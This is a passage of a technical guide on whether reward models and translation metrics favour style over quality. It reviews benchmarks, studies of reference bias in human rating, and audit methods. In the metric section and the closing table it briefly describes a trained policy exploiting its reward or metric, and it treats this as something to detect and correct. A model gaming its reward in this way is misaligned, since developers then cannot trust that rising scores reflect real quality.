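| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, where the correct response was the plainer one. It scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. The difference between a model's easy and hard scores shows the direction of its bias, which the overall average does not show.

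Some of what the benchmark counts as style is content. The concise correct responses to general questions average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the detailed versions must contain much more information. A reward model may be right to score responses higher for that information, though it should still detect the error in an incorrect response.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models' scores on their benchmark with the performance of policies trained with those models. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark. But they tested only four reward models, and even the higher correlation was not quite statistically significant.

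Scores have improved since. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained a reward model to list the differences between two responses and label each one as material or immaterial before judging. It averaged 76.1% on the same benchmark, compared with 70.1% for the best model of 2024. This may not be the highest score, because their comparison leaves out the strong Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The score also averages easy, normal and hard comparisons, so a model could raise it by detecting errors better without reducing its bias towards style.

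Removing all sensitivity to style would be a mistake, because readers care about style. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with grammatical or factual errors so that the pairs differed mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Three trained annotators scored each text, and at least two had to agree on which text in a pair was better.

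Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 model judges averaged 53.9%. The best result was 81.8% on English, from a reward model that writes out its reasoning first. The same model scored 73.3% on Chinese. The three reward models of this kind averaged about 65% over both languages, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the best score.

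The results call for some caution. Two different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the non-preferred ones.

Sometimes the user asks for a particular style. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts that differed in features such as formality, detail and technicality. They rewrote each prompt four times so that each answer best fit one version. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop.

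The best of 24 reward models chose the fitting answer in 70.0% of pairs, and the best score for picking it out of all four was 49.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model with the best pairwise score ranked the answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, in English, so the scores might differ for real users. Still, the results suggest that many reward models favour much the same style whatever the user wants. Controlled pairs should therefore come from prompts that don't ask for a style, with a separate set to test whether the reward favours a style when the prompt asks for it.

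### 3. Track style and reward during training

The developer can generate outputs for the same prompts at regular intervals and plot the reward alongside measures of style. A translation developer could track the average alignment distance and the frequency of reporting phrases, and an assistant developer could track length, headings and common openings. If a style measure keeps rising with the reward while the number of errors stays the same, the reward may be favouring style over quality.

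The exchange-rate test helps estimate how much of the reward's rise comes from style. In another invented example, the average reward rises by 0.10 while the share of outputs in the reference style goes from 20% to 60%. If that style adds 0.10 to an output's reward, as in the earlier table, the change in style accounts for 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 40% of the rise. The rest could come from better content or from a habit that nobody measured.

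Correlations between reward and style are easy to misread. Difficult questions may need long answers and also receive low rewards, which would hide a preference for length among answers to the same question. Algorithms such as GRPO compare outputs within one prompt, so the developer should sample several answers to each prompt and calculate the correlation within each set. Even then, a longer answer may receive a higher reward because it is more complete. The controlled pairs can help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

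Counts of phrases and headings can miss an author's overall manner. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response y is of a particular language model m:

Δₘ(y) = sₘ(y) − median of s(y) over the other models

Here sₘ(y) is the log-probability that model m gives to response y, divided by the response's length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the predictability common to all the models. Across ten language models and 4,800 responses, the correlation between Δ and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, since a response typical of a good model may be a good one.

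If an open model wrote the references, a developer can track Δ for that model to see whether the policy is beginning to sound like it. The same plot should include the starting model's outputs, because training can also amplify the starting model's own habits, as probably happened with the "Certainly!" openings.

### 4. Use a different kind of metric

A check is useful only if it relies on different evidence from the reward. A second learned metric is usually too similar. When Kovacs and colleagues chose translations with MetricX, scores on two other learned metrics also rose, but human raters saw no improvement. Replacing BLEU with chrF changes even less, because both count text shared with the same reference.

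For translation, a developer can count how many names and numbers from the source appear in the translation, or have a bilingual reader mark errors in a small sample. For an assistant, the developer can use questions with known answers and coding tasks with tests. If the training reward rises while these results stay flat or get worse, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

BLEU may drop because a policy's wording has improved, so counts of specific errors are easier to interpret than another similarity score. But these counts cover only part of quality, since a translation can keep every name and number and still be hard to read. The developer should also avoid using the metric to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, because that would make it part of the reward.

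### 5. Ask people who can't see the reference

Human comparison is the strongest test, but a reference may influence people too. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016), 25 people rated the same 100 Chinese–English machine translations. Four groups of five each compared the translations with a different human reference, and the other five people compared them with the Chinese source. The average rating on a five-point scale ranged from 1.98 with one reference to 2.74 with another. The translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself".

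Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found errors in the analysis by Fomicheva and Specia, who had argued that raters agreed more when they shared a reference. The confidence intervals were too narrow, and the difference in agreement was no longer significant after correction. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that the average ratings of raters with the same reference differed by up to 0.97, more than the 0.76 difference between the groups.

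That last comparison is unfair because the 0.97 is a difference between single people, while the 0.76 is a difference between averages of five people, which should vary less than half as much by chance. A rough calculation from the spreads Ma and colleagues list suggests that chance would usually separate the four groups by about 0.3, so the choice of reference probably did affect the ratings. It is less clear that raters rewarded similar wording, because the group with the highest average had the reference that shared the least wording with the translations, as measured by BLEU.

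Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing the reference. Crowd-workers rated the original output twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its own corrected version. A corrected version differs from the output only where the translator saw a problem, so good but unusual wording should not lower the rating. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish. BLEU correlated with the ratings against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588, respectively.

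They concluded that there was no significant evidence of reference bias. People depend on the reference's wording much less than BLEU does, but these correlations don't rule out a smaller bias. The translations varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation, whereas an audit may compare two good outputs that differ mainly in style. In one of their own exceptions, a correct Spanish translation of "a straightforward man" got a low rating when it used *sencillo* where the reference had *sincero*. The safest choice is to leave the reference out, as Fomicheva and Specia recommended.

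Showing raters the source instead of the reference can create a different bias. Freitag and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that raters find non-literal translations harder to judge. If they do, the comparison favours literal output.

Several changes to the rating procedure reduce these problems. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had professional translators compare the Microsoft system's Chinese–English output with human translations. The translators saw the two versions in random order and didn't know which was which. When they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine in 49.5% of cases and the human in 41.4%. With whole documents, they preferred the machine in 37.0% and the human in 52.0%. Showing whole documents should also be fairer to free translations,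 which may depend on neighbouring sentences to make sense.

Läubli and colleagues included some texts with shuffled words to catch raters who weren't reading, and had to replace one person's ratings. They found that professional translators saw a larger difference between human and machine translations than language researchers did. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* reports that poor sentences nearby can change a sentence's score, and that having all raters score a common set of texts reveals differences between the raters.

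For an audit, one group of bilingual professionals should read the source and both outputs as whole documents and mark specific errors. Another group should read only the outputs and choose the one that reads better, since without the source they can't reward a translation for following it. The developer can also mix in some of the controlled pairs to measure how much the raters themselves favour a literal style when the content is the same. If both groups prefer the trained policy, its gain is unlikely to come only from imitation. If only the group with the source prefers it, the developer should check whether the marked errors support that preference.

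The sample has to be large enough to detect a modest preference. In the document comparison, the human translation won 104 of the 178 comparisons that didn't end in a tie, a result that was narrowly significant at the 5% level. An audit with 50 comparisons would probably miss a preference of that size.

### Choosing what to do next

If a trained reward model has a simple bias, such as one about length, the developer may be able to remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues took the model's internal representations of verbose and concise answers and calculated the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every new response:

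h′ = h − (p · h)p

A simple correction reduced the length bias in the mathematics test, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper considers sensitivity to a particular model's style too entangled with content for this kind of correction, so fixing it is more likely to need new training pairs.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
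| The gain holds with every set of references, errors fall and both groups of people prefer the policy | Better quality | Keep the reward and repeat the audit after further training |
| The gain disappears with other writers in the same style | Imitation of particular writers | Use references from more writers and average the scores |
| The gain survives with other writers but reverses with paraphrases | Imitation of a shared style | Replace the references with paraphrases, or use them only to check content |
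| Wrong answers in the reference style beat correct plain ones | Style pays more than accuracy | Train on pairs with matching styles, or add a separate penalty for errors |
| Short wrong answers beat long correct ones | Overcorrection for length | Weaken the length correction or remove the length direction |
| A habit grows although it is rare in the references | Training has amplified a habit of the starting model | Strengthen the KL penalty or penalise the habit directly |
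| The training metric rises but errors increase | The policy is exploiting the metric | Go back to an earlier version and combine different kinds of metric |
| Every automatic score rises but people see no improvement | The metrics share a fault, or the human test is too small | Calculate the sample size needed, then have experts mark errors |
| People prefer the policy only when they see the source | Better accuracy, or raters who favour literal text | Compare the marked errors and check the raters on controlled pairs |
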